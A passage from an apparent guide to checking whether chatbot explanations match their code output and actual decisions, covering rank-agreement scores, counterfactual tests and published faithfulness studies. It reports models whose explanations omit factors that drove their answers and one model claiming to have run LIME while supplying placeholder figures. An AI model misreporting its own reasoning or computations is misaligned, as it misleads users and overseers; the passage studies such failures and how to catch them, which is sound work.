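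Spearman's rho measures how far predictors have moved. If $d_j$ is the difference between predictor $j$'s rank in the account and its rank in the output, and there are $n$ predictors without ties, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's tau counts pairs instead. A pair agrees if the account and the output put the same predictor first. With $C$ pairs that agree and $D$ that disagree,

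$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Both scores are 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The share of pairs that agree, which Krishna and colleagues call pairwise rank agreement, contains the same information as tau when there are no ties. If 80% of pairs agree and 20% disagree, tau is 0.6.

### The running example

The output ranks duration, checking account, amount, savings and age. The account ranks checking account, duration, savings, amount and age. Only age is in the same position in both rankings, so the rank accuracy is 1/5.

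The top three predictors in the code's output are duration, checking account and amount. The top three in the chatbot's explanation are checking account, duration and savings. The lists share two predictors, so the overlap is 2/3.

For rho, four predictors each moved one place and age stayed where it was. The squared differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. For tau, five predictors make ten pairs. The explanation reverses two of them, duration with checking account and amount with savings, and keeps the other eight in the same order. Tau is therefore (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6.

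The one quoted value, 0.058, is the checking account's true score, so value accuracy is 1/1, but the rank given with it doesn't match the output. Sign accuracy can't be calculated because permutation importance has no sign.

Rank accuracy looks so poor because each swap puts two predictors in the wrong position, so the two swaps here account for all four errors. A score of 4/5 is impossible because if one predictor in a complete ranking is out of place, at least one other must be too.

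Comparing the account with two invented rankings and with random orders shows how differently the scores behave.

| Ranking | Rank accuracy | Top-three overlap | Rho | Tau | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's account | 1/5 | 2/3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 8 of 10 |
| Output with duration and age swapped | 3/5 | 2/3 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 3 of 10 |
| Output with age moved to first place | 0/5 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.2 | 6 of 10 |
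| Average of all random orders | 1/5 | 3/5 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 10 |

The chatbot's ranking scored no better than a random order on rank accuracy, and a ranking that puts age first and duration last scored much better. Anyone who relied on that score alone would prefer the age-first ranking, which is the worst in the table. Top-three overlap can't distinguish the three rankings.

Overlap is hard to interpret when the list covers most of the predictors. Krishna and colleagues calculated top-five overlap for a table with only seven predictors. Two random lists would share 71% of their top five on average, so an overlap of 75% would be little better than chance.

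Five predictors are also too few for a high correlation to prove much. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 have a tau of at least 0.6, so a random order would do as well as the chatbot about one time in nine. Eight orders, or one in fifteen, have a rho of at least 0.8. This is a reason to look at which pairs disagree as well as at the score.

### Allowing for ties

None of these scores accounts for how far apart the importance scores are, so they treat the two swaps in the running example alike, even though only one is clearly an error.

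The gap of 0.004 between duration and the checking account is within the shuffle noise, so the chatbot's order for that pair doesn't clearly contradict the output. The gap of 0.023 between amount and savings is more than four times the noise, so the chatbot's order for that pair is wrong.

Excluding the first pair leaves nine pairs, and the chatbot's account agrees with the output on eight of them. The equivalent of tau is (8 − 1)/9, or 0.78. A statistics program may print 0.74 instead, because a common version called tau-b uses a different denominator when one ranking has ties. Rank accuracy also rises from one correct position in five to three if first or second place is acceptable for both duration and the checking account.

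Excluding a pair doesn't make the chatbot's claim about it correct. The chatbot wrote that the checking account was the strongest predictor, but the output doesn't support that. Calling the two predictors roughly equal would have been accurate. The checker can list unsupported claims separately from contradictions.

An explanation can also avoid errors by leaving pairs unranked. Suppose one says only that the checking account matters most, that duration, savings and amount also matter, and that age has little effect. Of the nine pairs with a clear order, it ranks six, all correctly. It avoids the chatbot's error by not ranking amount against savings. Its score of 6 out of 6 should therefore be reported with the number of pairs it left unranked, which is three.

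### Which score to use

The choice depends on what someone will do with the ranking. Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists when they consider two explanations to disagree. A different set of top predictors mattered to 84% of them, a different direction to 76%, a different order among the top predictors to 72%, and a different order between particular predictors of interest to 64%. They typically looked at the top five to ten predictors. Almost all of them, 24 of the 25, thought that importance values from different methods weren't directly comparable. (An account and the output it describes use the same method, so a chatbot that quotes a score should quote it exactly.)

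Top-k overlap suits a lender who wants to keep only three of the five columns on an application form, because the order within the three doesn't matter. The chatbot's second swap crosses the boundary between third and fourth place, so a lender who followed its account would keep savings and drop the more important loan amount. The overlap of 2/3 can sound acceptable if no one checks which predictor is missing.

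If a loan officer wants to know whether savings matter more than the loan amount, the chatbot's explanation gives the wrong answer, and its agreement with the code on eight other pairs of predictors doesn't help.

For an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan, the direction of each predictor's effect and the data values matter at least as much as the predictors' order. An explanation that ranks three predictors correctly but presents a strength as a weakness could lead the applicant to change the wrong thing. The checker should check sign and value accuracy first, then whether the top reason is correct.

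Tau, or the share of pairs that agree, is better for comparing chatbots over many accounts because it doesn't count a swap twice and is easy to adapt to ties and omissions. Rho suits cases in which one large move is much worse than several small ones, because it squares the distance. Rank accuracy is mainly useful for comparison with published studies that report it. The checker should report whichever average they use next to the share of accounts with at least one clear error, since a reader usually has only one account and doesn't benefit from the accuracy of the others.

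### Reasons that the output can't confirm

The last column of the extraction table needs different treatment. The running example's output provides no evidence on whether longer loans leave more time for something to go wrong, and no agreement score covers that statement.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues extract each such reason as a general statement that someone could check without the account. For a football team that committed many fouls, the statement might be that people don't appreciate aggressive play. They then tried to rate these statements by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

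Perplexity worked as a measure when people had altered the statements by hand. It rose for all but five of the 47 reasons that the researchers made less sensible. It failed on accounts that models had written from falsified importance tables. The models had to explain false effects, yet perplexity didn't rise consistently, and it fell for accounts by Llama 3 and Mistral Large. This is probably because the models found sensible-sounding reasons for the false effects. He and Martens tried the same measure, found the results uninformative and dropped it.

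Even a reliable measure of plausibility wouldn't be enough, because a plausible reason can be false. Each reason needs evidence for what it specifically claims. "Longer loans leave more time for something to go wrong" contains two claims. The first is that longer loans default more often. The user can check this by asking for the default rate at each loan duration, calculated from the same table.

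The second claim is that the extra time causes the higher default rate. If time is the whole explanation, long and short loans should default at about the same rate in the first year and differ only later. But weaker borrowers may ask for longer loans because they need lower monthly payments, in which case long loans would probably default more often even in the first year. Testing this requires the date of each default, and the table in the running example records only whether the borrower defaulted.

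## Checking a chatbot's account of its own judgement

When a loan officer asks the chatbot itself whether to approve an applicant, there are no printed scores to check its stated reasons against. The officer has to change the applicant's details and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing one detail at a time

An invented applicant is 24, has an overdrawn checking account and little in savings, and wants to borrow 8,000 euros for 36 months. The officer sends the chatbot this application 50 times, identically worded and each time in a new conversation. The chatbot refuses 30 times, or 60%. At that rate, two identical requests would get different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so getting a different answer after changing the age once would not show that age affected the decision.

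Next, the officer changes one detail, leaves the rest alone and sends the new version 50 times, then repeats this for each of the other details. A detail's effect is the drop in the refusal rate after the officer changes it. The last column shows how many of the chatbot's 50 explanations for the original application gave that detail as a reason.

| Change to the application | Refusals out of 50 | Effect (percentage points) | Explanations that mention the detail |
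|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | – | – |
| Checking account in credit, not overdrawn | 9 | 42 | 96% |
| Age 45, not 24 | 15 | 30 | 0% |
| Duration 12 months, not 36 | 21 | 18 | 90% |
| Large savings, not small | 24 | 12 | 30% |
| Amount 3,000 euros, not 8,000 | 26 | 8 | 80% |

With 50 answers per version, the 95% margin of error on each effect is 17 to 19 points. The checking account and age clearly matter, but the other three details might not. Sending each version 500 times would cut the margin to about 6 points. That would confirm all five effects if they stayed the same size, but it wouldn't settle whether savings matter more than the amount.

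A typical explanation from this chatbot names the checking account and the loan's duration and amount. It is right about the checking account, but it leaves out age, which has the second-largest effect. An applicant who believed this explanation and asked for a smaller loan might gain very little.

Every version needs the same request for an explanation because asking a model to explain itself may change its decision, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They also warn that removing a comma can change an answer, so it is worth adding a version that changes only the wording, such as "three years" for "36 months". If that moves the refusal rate by 10 points, a 12-point effect for savings is weak evidence that savings influence the decision.

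These effects apply to one applicant. To rank the details across applicants, the officer can vary all the details at random over a few hundred applications and fit a logistic regression (a weighted sum for yes-or-no outcomes) to the chatbot's answers. Putting the weights on a common scale gives a computed ranking of what the chatbot relies on. The officer can then use the usual agreement scores to compare this with the chatbot's stated ranking.

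### Effects compared with mentions

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of test on written questions. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, traits and skills, but never gender.

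For the main study, GPT-4o listed the separate facts in each question and rewrote the question with one fact removed or replaced. The model under test answered each version 50 times. Matton and colleagues measured the effect of a fact by how far the spread of answers moved:

$$D=\sum_{y} q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of answers to the original question that are $y$, and $q(y)$ is that share after the change. In the loan example, $D$ is 0.37 for the checking account and 0.18 for age. Unlike a difference in refusal rates, $D$ works for questions with more than two possible answers, but it doesn't show the direction of the change.

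Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects of the facts and how often the explanations mention them. A score of 1 means mentions rise exactly in line with effects. They also pooled information across questions, because a correlation over a few facts is unreliable. A plain correlation between the effects and mentions in the loan table is 0.06. Leaving age out of the calculation raises it to 0.53, so the explanations' omission of age accounts for much of the low score.

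The researchers tested three models on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets show 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

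The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, all of which are now old. But every interval lies above zero, so the explanations had some connection with what drove the answers.

The results on individual questions are more worrying. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell because the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, which made the question no clearer, it frequently picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered its caution, probably because of safety training, but this never appeared in its explanations.

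GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, but only 2% of its explanations mentioned wealth, which had a sizeable effect on its answers (0.28). A good overall score can therefore hide an important omission.

### When input changes mislead

Changing one detail can create an applicant who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job. The chatbot may treat such an application as a mistake, so its answer shows little about how it judges real people. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied the Matton method to breast cancer records and got medically inconsistent ones. They recommend comparing real cases that differ in only one or two details, although a small table may contain few such pairs.

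Correlated details cause a different problem. If the officer deletes the applicant's age but leaves the word "student", the chatbot can still guess that the applicant is young, so the measured effect of age will be too small. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails with correlated details and suggest changing several at once. The officer could change age and occupation together and report one effect for the pair.

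A chatbot may also fill gaps with what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models may still predict the sentiment of a text after every word that expresses it has been removed. Replacing a detail is usually better than deleting it, but the size of the change then matters. Changing the age from 24 to 26 would probably have had a much smaller effect than changing it to 45.

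Testing one detail at a time can miss the effect of a combination. Suppose a chatbot refuses anyone who has an overdrawn account or small savings. Our applicant has both, so correcting only one leaves the refusal in place, and neither detail appears to matter. The officer has to change both together to see their effect. If none of the stated reasons has an effect on its own, the officer should test them in pairs before concluding that the explanation was false.

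### Code that describes the chatbot's rule

A loan officer who distrusts a prose explanation might ask the chatbot to write its rule as code. The chatbot might produce a short program that adds three points for an overdrawn account and two for a loan of more than 24 months, and refuses anyone with four or more. The program runs, gives the same answer every time and looks like a record of the decision.

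The chatbot's program is a record of how it reached its answer only if the chatbot ran the program before deciding and followed the result. Otherwise the chatbot wrote the program afterwards, as it writes any other explanation. Shuffling the program's inputs would then give correct importance scores for the program, but those scores wouldn't show what drove the chatbot's earlier answer.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues provide the closest evidence in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026). They asked three models whether pairs of records described the same thing, such as a book or a camera, and how much each field had contributed to the answer. For 20 pairs per model, they then asked for the exact procedure used to produce the scores.

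ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and supplied the formulas, but it had not run it. In several replies it admitted that its figures were "illustrative placeholders" or came from a rule of thumb. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said it had not run the full method. Llama 3.1 8B described a different procedure from one pair to the next. Formulas are therefore no evidence that a chatbot did a calculation, and there is no reason to treat a program differently.

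The officer can test the program by giving it and the chatbot the same new applications. The invented program ignores age, so it treats the applicant the same at 24 and 45, while the chatbot refuses the applicant 60% of the time at 24 and 30% of the time at 45. If the chatbot approves 90% of applicants, a program that approves everyone will agree with it 90% of the time. The test should therefore concentrate on applicants close to the program's cut-off and on pairs that differ only in something the program ignores.

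A chatbot's stated rule sometimes does match its decisions. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), a language model sorted examples according to a hidden logical rule and stated the rule it had worked out. In an annotated sample, the stated rule agreed with the model's sorting 95.5% of the time. But the prompt asked for the rule as part of the task, so the model may have been following a rule it had just written down. Asking for a rule before the decisions may therefore be more useful than asking for one afterwards.

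### Stated directions on financial data

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, tested a setting much closer to the loan officer's. They gave four small open models tables of figures and asked for the probability that a Polish company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan, or that a financial worker in Hong Kong would lose a licence. They then computed SHAP values for 250 cases per task. Each loan took about 440 calls to the model, so the 250 loans took roughly 110,000.

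For each numerical predictor, the researchers calculated the correlation between its values and its SHAP values. They labelled the predictor's impact positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. In a separate prompt, they gave the model only the predictor's name and asked it to choose one of the same three labels.

Averaged over the three tasks, the stated label matched the measured one for 25 to 50% of predictors, depending on the model, and for 29 to 57% when the prompt also asked for a brief reason. Guessing would match 33%. On the loan data, Gemma 2 9B labelled eight of twelve predictors correctly with either prompt, while Qwen 2.5 7B labelled four correctly, or three when the prompt asked for a reason.

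AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models don't understand how they make their own predictions, and suspect that the models answer from associations with the predictors' names. The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the researchers asked what impact a predictor would have on the classification task, not on the model's own predictions. A model might correctly say that high debt goes with bankruptcy, yet misuse the debt figure when it makes a prediction.

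The models also performed poorly on the tasks, with average AUCs between 0.53 and 0.64, and all four are far weaker than current chatbots. The study is a good reason to test a stated direction before accepting it, but it doesn't provide a usable error rate for a chatbot explaining a particular refusal.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a chatbot says it refused a loan because the account was overdrawn, a reader should expect a similar applicant whose account is in credit to have a better chance of approval.

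The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each of the 7,000 test items paired a case with a similar one that differed in at most two details. Five other language models saw the tested model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once with the tested model's explanation and once without it.

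The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. If $A$ is the predictors' accuracy,

$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 of the possible 30 points, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37%, and every model's explanations helped on average. Gains varied widely by subject, averaging 43% across the models for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

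Explanations seem to help people too. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, report that explanations made human participants more accurate and more confident. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the altered questions.

An explanation might help because it is sensible, even if it contains no information about the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain was 30 to 36% with a model's own explanations and 28 to 33% with the substitutes. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence of self-knowledge. But the substitutes produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of it didn't depend on the model explaining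 itself.

The same study counted the worst failures, in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. This happened in about 7% of cases for frontier models and in 13 to 15% for two very small models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

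Some of these failures may be due to chance rather than to the explanations. Each model answered each case only once, so an unusual answer could make a good explanation look misleading. For Qwen3 32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of only 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so chance doesn't account for most of the shortfall.

### Models with known weights

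All these tests have to estimate what drives a model. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) came closer to knowing this in advance because they trained the preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The models learned to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. The training data contained 50 choices per character but not the weights.

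The researchers fitted logistic regressions to each model's choices between new options to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each feature. The model couldn't work out the answers from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without this training, the same models' reports had almost no correlation with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01). A correlation of 0.54 is well above chance, but the reports still account for only about 29% of the variation in the learned weights, so many individual reported weights were far from the learned values.

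Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlation for preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. For comparison, the best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

The researchers don't claim that the models looked inward. Learning to choose in a certain way may also have taught the models to describe themselves that way. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say the study had strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but they also note that the models may have relied on stored self-knowledge. They are more critical of other research on introspection. In one earlier experiment, models predicted labels derived from their own internal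 activity, but Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did at least as well.

The distinction matters to the loan officer because a stored description of how a chatbot usually treats applicants could be accurate on average but fail to explain a particular decision. For example, an odd phrase in the application might have changed the answer.

A model can also follow a rule well but report it badly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models. Partway through training, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After more training on choices alone, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose about as well, yet their reports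 ended up negatively correlated with their choices. So making consistent, sensible loan decisions doesn't show that a chatbot can explain them.

Atkinson and colleagues could also tell good reporters from bad ones by looking inside the models. In the good reporters, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting. That check requires the model's weights, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

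### Relying on one explanation

The evidence for self-explanations comes from averages. Mayne and colleagues found better predictions over thousands of cases, and Plunkett and colleagues found a correlation over 500 weights. An auditor who reads a thousand refusals could reasonably use the explanations to decide what to investigate. If 600 of the explanations mention the checking account, that is a good place to start, but the explanations can't be relied on to reveal a bias like the one about age.

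The evidence against these explanations comes from individual questions and answers. The nursing explanations never mentioned gender, and about one in fourteen explanations from frontier models left every predictor wrong. Teofili and colleagues also found that an explanation can depend on how someone asks for it. When they used three styles of prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings for the same pair of records often had a Kendall's tau between 0 and 0.5. These results don't contradict the evidence in favour of the explanations, because explanations can be informative on average and still be wrong about the applicant an officer is assessing.

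Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument that a person can evaluate. The officer can judge whether an overdrawn account is a good reason to refuse a loan, whatever made the chatbot refuse it. This works only for the reasons the chatbot gives, so it offers no protection against a reason it leaves out.

For a single applicant, the officer can quickly test the chatbot's account by asking what change would have reversed its decision, then making that change in a new conversation. When Teofili and colleagues did this with whole fields of a record, the models' own suggestions reversed the answer in 63 to 81% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Suggestions found by methods that searched by altering the records did so in 82 to 100%. The officer should send the original and changed versions several times each, and should also change any detail that shouldn't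 matter, such as age, even if the chatbot never mentioned it.

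## Preventing and repairing mismatches

When the code has already printed importance scores, the chatbot only has to report the predictors in the order those scores give. The easiest way to help it do this is to write a better request. Someone who produces many explanations can also have software insert the figures, or have a checker compare the prose with the output and return it for correction if they disagree.

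### What to ask the chatbot for

For the running example, a request might read:

> Write and run the code before you interpret anything. Print one table of all five predictors, sorted by importance, with the standard deviation of each score. Copy that table into your reply, then describe it. Call two predictors tied if their scores differ by less than 0.005. Mark every statement that does not come from the table.

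The first instruction is meant to stop the chatbot from ranking predictors by name alone, though the chatbot can ignore it. Asking for all five predictors keeps the chatbot from guessing about those with small scores. The 0.005 limit is only a rough rule for ties.

Copying the table lets readers compare the scores with the prose, though the table in the sandbox's output is still the one to trust. The last instruction should make the chatbot mark the reasons it adds, such as the remark that savings give borrowers a cushion.

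Evidence from 2024 suggests that detailed instructions help. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues replaced their short prompt with the long one, the share of predictors given the correct position rose from 64–80% to 82–93%, and the share given the correct direction rose from 77–92% to 96–99%. Accuracy on data values hardly changed, because the models already got at least 94% of them right. Even with the long prompt, the best model misplaced about one predictor in thirteen.

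A more recent test found less benefit from instructions. In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro write up the results of 30 clinical trials using seven methods, with 120 reports per method. Reviewers who didn't know which method was used then judged whether each report gave the correct direction of the treatment's effect, for example that it lowered blood pressure rather than raised it.

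| Method | Right direction | Reversed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special controls | 103 | 14 | 3 |
| Instruction to stay faithful to the results | 102 | 10 | 8 |
| Fixed output format | 103 | 13 | 4 |
| Required citations to the evidence | 102 | 6 | 12 |
| Second pass to check and rewrite the draft | 98 | 11 | 11 |
| Model picks the contents of a template, software writes it out | 102 | 17 | 1 |
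| Software states each finding, model links them | 116 | 0 | 4 |

Asking for faithfulness or citations reduced reversed findings but didn't increase correct reports, because more reports became unclear. The second pass didn't help either, and in a separate test on brain scans it took more than twice as long as writing without controls. The main benefit of a careful request is therefore probably the table it produces, which lets a reader catch the remaining errors.

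### Letting software insert the figures

A model can't mistype a figure if software inserts it. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, had models write sentences containing references to fields in a data file instead of figures. Software then replaced each reference with the stored value.

To prevent errors in a ranking, the names and their order have to come from the program's saved output, as well as the scores. Suppose the program saves its scores as a sorted list. The model could write `The {{first.name}} matters most ({{first.score}})`, which the software turns into "The loan duration matters most (0.062)". But the model could also write `The checking account matters most ({{checking.score}})`, which becomes "The checking account matters most (0.058)". That sentence has the right score but the wrong rank.

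In summaries of basketball games, more than 99.5% of the references pointed to the correct field. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also asked 60 people to check summaries, some of which contained a planted error. When they could see where each figure came from, they finished about 20% faster but were no better at finding the errors.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a check for numbers that the model types itself. The model attaches the ID of a stored figure to each number. The software that displays the reply compares the number with the stored figure and marks it as verified only if they match. A number without an ID gets no mark.

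Whoever runs the system decides how close a match has to be. In Solatorio's demonstration, the model gave the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69%, but the stored figure was 5.69201612823412, so a rule that required an exact match produced a warning. Importance scores need a rule that allows some rounding, but rounding to two decimals is too much because duration and the checking account would both score 0.06.

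This check covers only the number, so if the model wrote that savings scored 0.035 but attached the ID for the loan amount, the software would mark the figure as verified. It also can't yet verify figures the model calculates from others, such as "almost three times as important". Solatorio proves that a number without a matching stored figure never gets the mark, but doesn't report how often models attach the IDs.

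Peng's *Why Your LLM Agent Gives a Different P-Value Every Time* describes a tool that hides the numbers from the model. The model receives only an ID and a label such as "p-value", so it can't retype or round the numbers. It also can't compare scores, so the software would have to supply the order for a ranking.

### Correct figures in wrong statements

A model can still misinterpret a figure that software has inserted correctly. In the trial reports by Fan and colleagues, the template version reversed 17 findings, slightly more than the version with no controls.

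In one set of participants in their brain-scan data, 10,041 connections between brain regions differed between obese people and people of normal weight. Only 8 differed after adjustment for body mass index, which had defined the two groups. A template can print 10,041 correctly but wrongly present those differences as effects of obesity separate from body mass index.

An automated check of the figures can miss such errors. One free-form report reversed a trial's finding but reused figures from the source, and a scoring tool called FActScore gave it full marks.

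Fan and colleagues' own method, claim-locked reporting, sets more of the report's content before the model starts writing. Software lists the permitted claims, each with its source, figures, direction and strongest allowed wording. The software then writes out the figures and directions, and the model adds only linking sentences.

None of the 120 claim-locked trial reports reversed a finding. The method almost guaranteed this, because the software copied each finding's direction from a label in the dataset. Claim-locking also made reports more consistent. Repeated reports of the same brain-scan results shared 32% of their figures without controls, 61% with the template and 98.5% with claim-locking.

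For five predictors, a short program can write the whole ranking:

> Loan duration (0.062) and checking account (0.058) matter most and are too close to rank. Loan amount (0.035) is third, savings (0.012) fourth and age (0.004) fifth.

The chatbot can add context around this passage, but it shouldn't rewrite it. If the output is wrong, the passage will be wrong too, so this method wouldn't have prevented the seven error patterns at the eye hospital that arose before Claude wrote up its results.

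### Sending the account back for correction

If a user wants fuller prose, the model can write freely and then correct its mistakes. He and Martens tested this on 100 accounts that each explained one prediction and covered four predictors. The predictions came from five datasets on students, football, German loans, diabetes and strokes. To leave room for improvement, they started with the worst of four batches of accounts by an older DeepSeek model.

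In the simplest design, the writer, a language model, gets a list of the errors that extraction and comparison have found, along with its original instructions and the SHAP table. The list might mark the account's value for savings as wrong without giving the right value. The writer revises the account, and the process repeats.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both extractor and writer, the number of accounts flagged as unfaithful fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. The share of correct positions rose from 90.5% to 99%.

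He and Martens expected a critic to make revision more efficient. The critic looked up the correct rank, direction or value and told the writer what to change. With this advice, 9 of Claude's accounts were still flagged after two revisions, or 8 when ordinary code generated the advice without a language model summarising it.

Some of the critic's advice was too narrow. One account introduced the least important predictor with "most critically", and the critic told the writer to reorder the sentences and change nothing else. The sentences were already in the right order, so the writer left the misleading phrase in place. When Claude was told only that there was a rank error, it was freer to change the wording.

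However, the gap between 3 and 9 overstates the difference, because the clearer wording in the simplest design also made the accounts easier for the extractor to read, which reduced false alarms. After reading the flagged accounts, He and Martens judged the designs with and without a critic to be comparable.

Adding an agent that suggested smoother wording did more harm. After two revisions, 25 to 28 explanations were unfaithful, almost as many as at the start. In the version where code wrote the corrections, rank accuracy fell on four of the five datasets.

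For one loan, the agent suggested moving an unfavourable predictor after all the favourable ones to make the text flow better, which would have broken the order of importance. At other times it suggested reversing a predictor's direction to fit common sense. A user who wants smoother prose should therefore ask for it before the check, or check the account again afterwards.

### Other models and voting

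He and Martens ran the same designs with four other models. They also replaced the single extractor with five different models, which voted on each rank, direction and value. The table shows how many of the 100 accounts were still flagged after two revisions. The first number in each cell is for a single extractor and the second is for the vote. For the last two columns, ordinary code generated the corrections.

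| Writer | Errors listed | Corrections given | Corrections and advice on wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 / 1 | 8 / 6 | 25 / 20 |
| GPT-5 | 6 / 4 | 10 / 8 | 24 / 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14 / 15 | 7 / 7 | 24 / 32 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 / 7 | 5 / 8 | 41 / 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 / 15 | 12 / 8 | 35 / 27 |

Claude and GPT-5 could usually find the right answer in the table once they were told there was an error. The other three did better when the feedback included the answer. DeepSeek still failed 14 times with a bare list of errors, and 10 of those failures came from the vague feedback. All five models are now old, but when a chatbot fails to fix an error the user has pointed out, the obvious next step is to give it the correct order.

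Long rankings were harder to repair. After two revisions with corrections from code and a single extractor, GPT-5 got 97% of positions right in accounts of four predictors but only 83% in accounts of eight. Claude's share fell less, from 96% to 94%. Asking for only the top few predictors may therefore prevent some errors.

Voting consistently helped Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but it often made DeepSeek's results worse, apparently because DeepSeek was the best extractor and the others outvoted it. He and Martens examined 18 extraction mistakes that remained after voting in the runs with Claude as the writer. In ten of them, two of the five models had read the account correctly, in four only one had, and in the other four none had. The usual cause was vague wording, which can mislead several models at once, so rewriting a vague sentence is likely to help more than adding another voter.

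### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

In the runs without voting, one model both wrote the accounts and extracted the claims, so it could misread its own wording in a way that hid an error. He and Martens checked for false alarms but not for missed errors, partly because the small 2024 extraction test had found none. The figure of 3 in 100 therefore counts only flagged accounts, and some of the other 97 may also contain errors.

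Using code to compare the claims with the table reduces the risk. Suppose the writer puts the checking account first because lenders care about it, and the extractor is biased toward the same ranking. The extractor records the checking account as first, but the code finds that duration is first in the output. The code catches the error despite the shared bias because it compares the claim directly with the output.

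Vague wording is a bigger risk, because the extractor may treat the order in which predictors are mentioned as a ranking and pass an explanation in which a reader would see no ranking.

The protection is weaker when a language model makes the judgement itself. In *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that draws a chart to test each statistical finding, for example to see whether a single extreme case produces a correlation. GPT-5.1 then decides whether the finding stands. GPT-5.1 also graded the finished reports and gave 87% of them top marks for factual accuracy and consistency with the charts. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a model used as a judge can share preferences with the system it grades.

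A user can test a checker by planting errors, such as swapping savings and loan amount in a correct account, and seeing whether the checker detects them. The test is more useful with several swaps, some worded explicitly and others vaguely. An extractor from a different company is less likely to repeat the writer's mistakes, but the voting results show that different models can misread the same sentence.

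### When to accept an account

How much checking an account needs depends on what someone will do with it. None of these studies sets a standard for accepting one, so the rule below is a suggestion. Each level in the table includes the requirements of the levels above it.

| Stakes | Example | Accept the account only if |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Deciding which columns to explore next | Code ran, the output covers every predictor, and the user takes the order from the output |
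| Medium | An internal report, or a choice of questions for an application form | A clean rerun gives the same scores within the expected noise, each score belongs to the predictor named beside it, the account reverses no clear pair, and every figure and direction has a source in the output |
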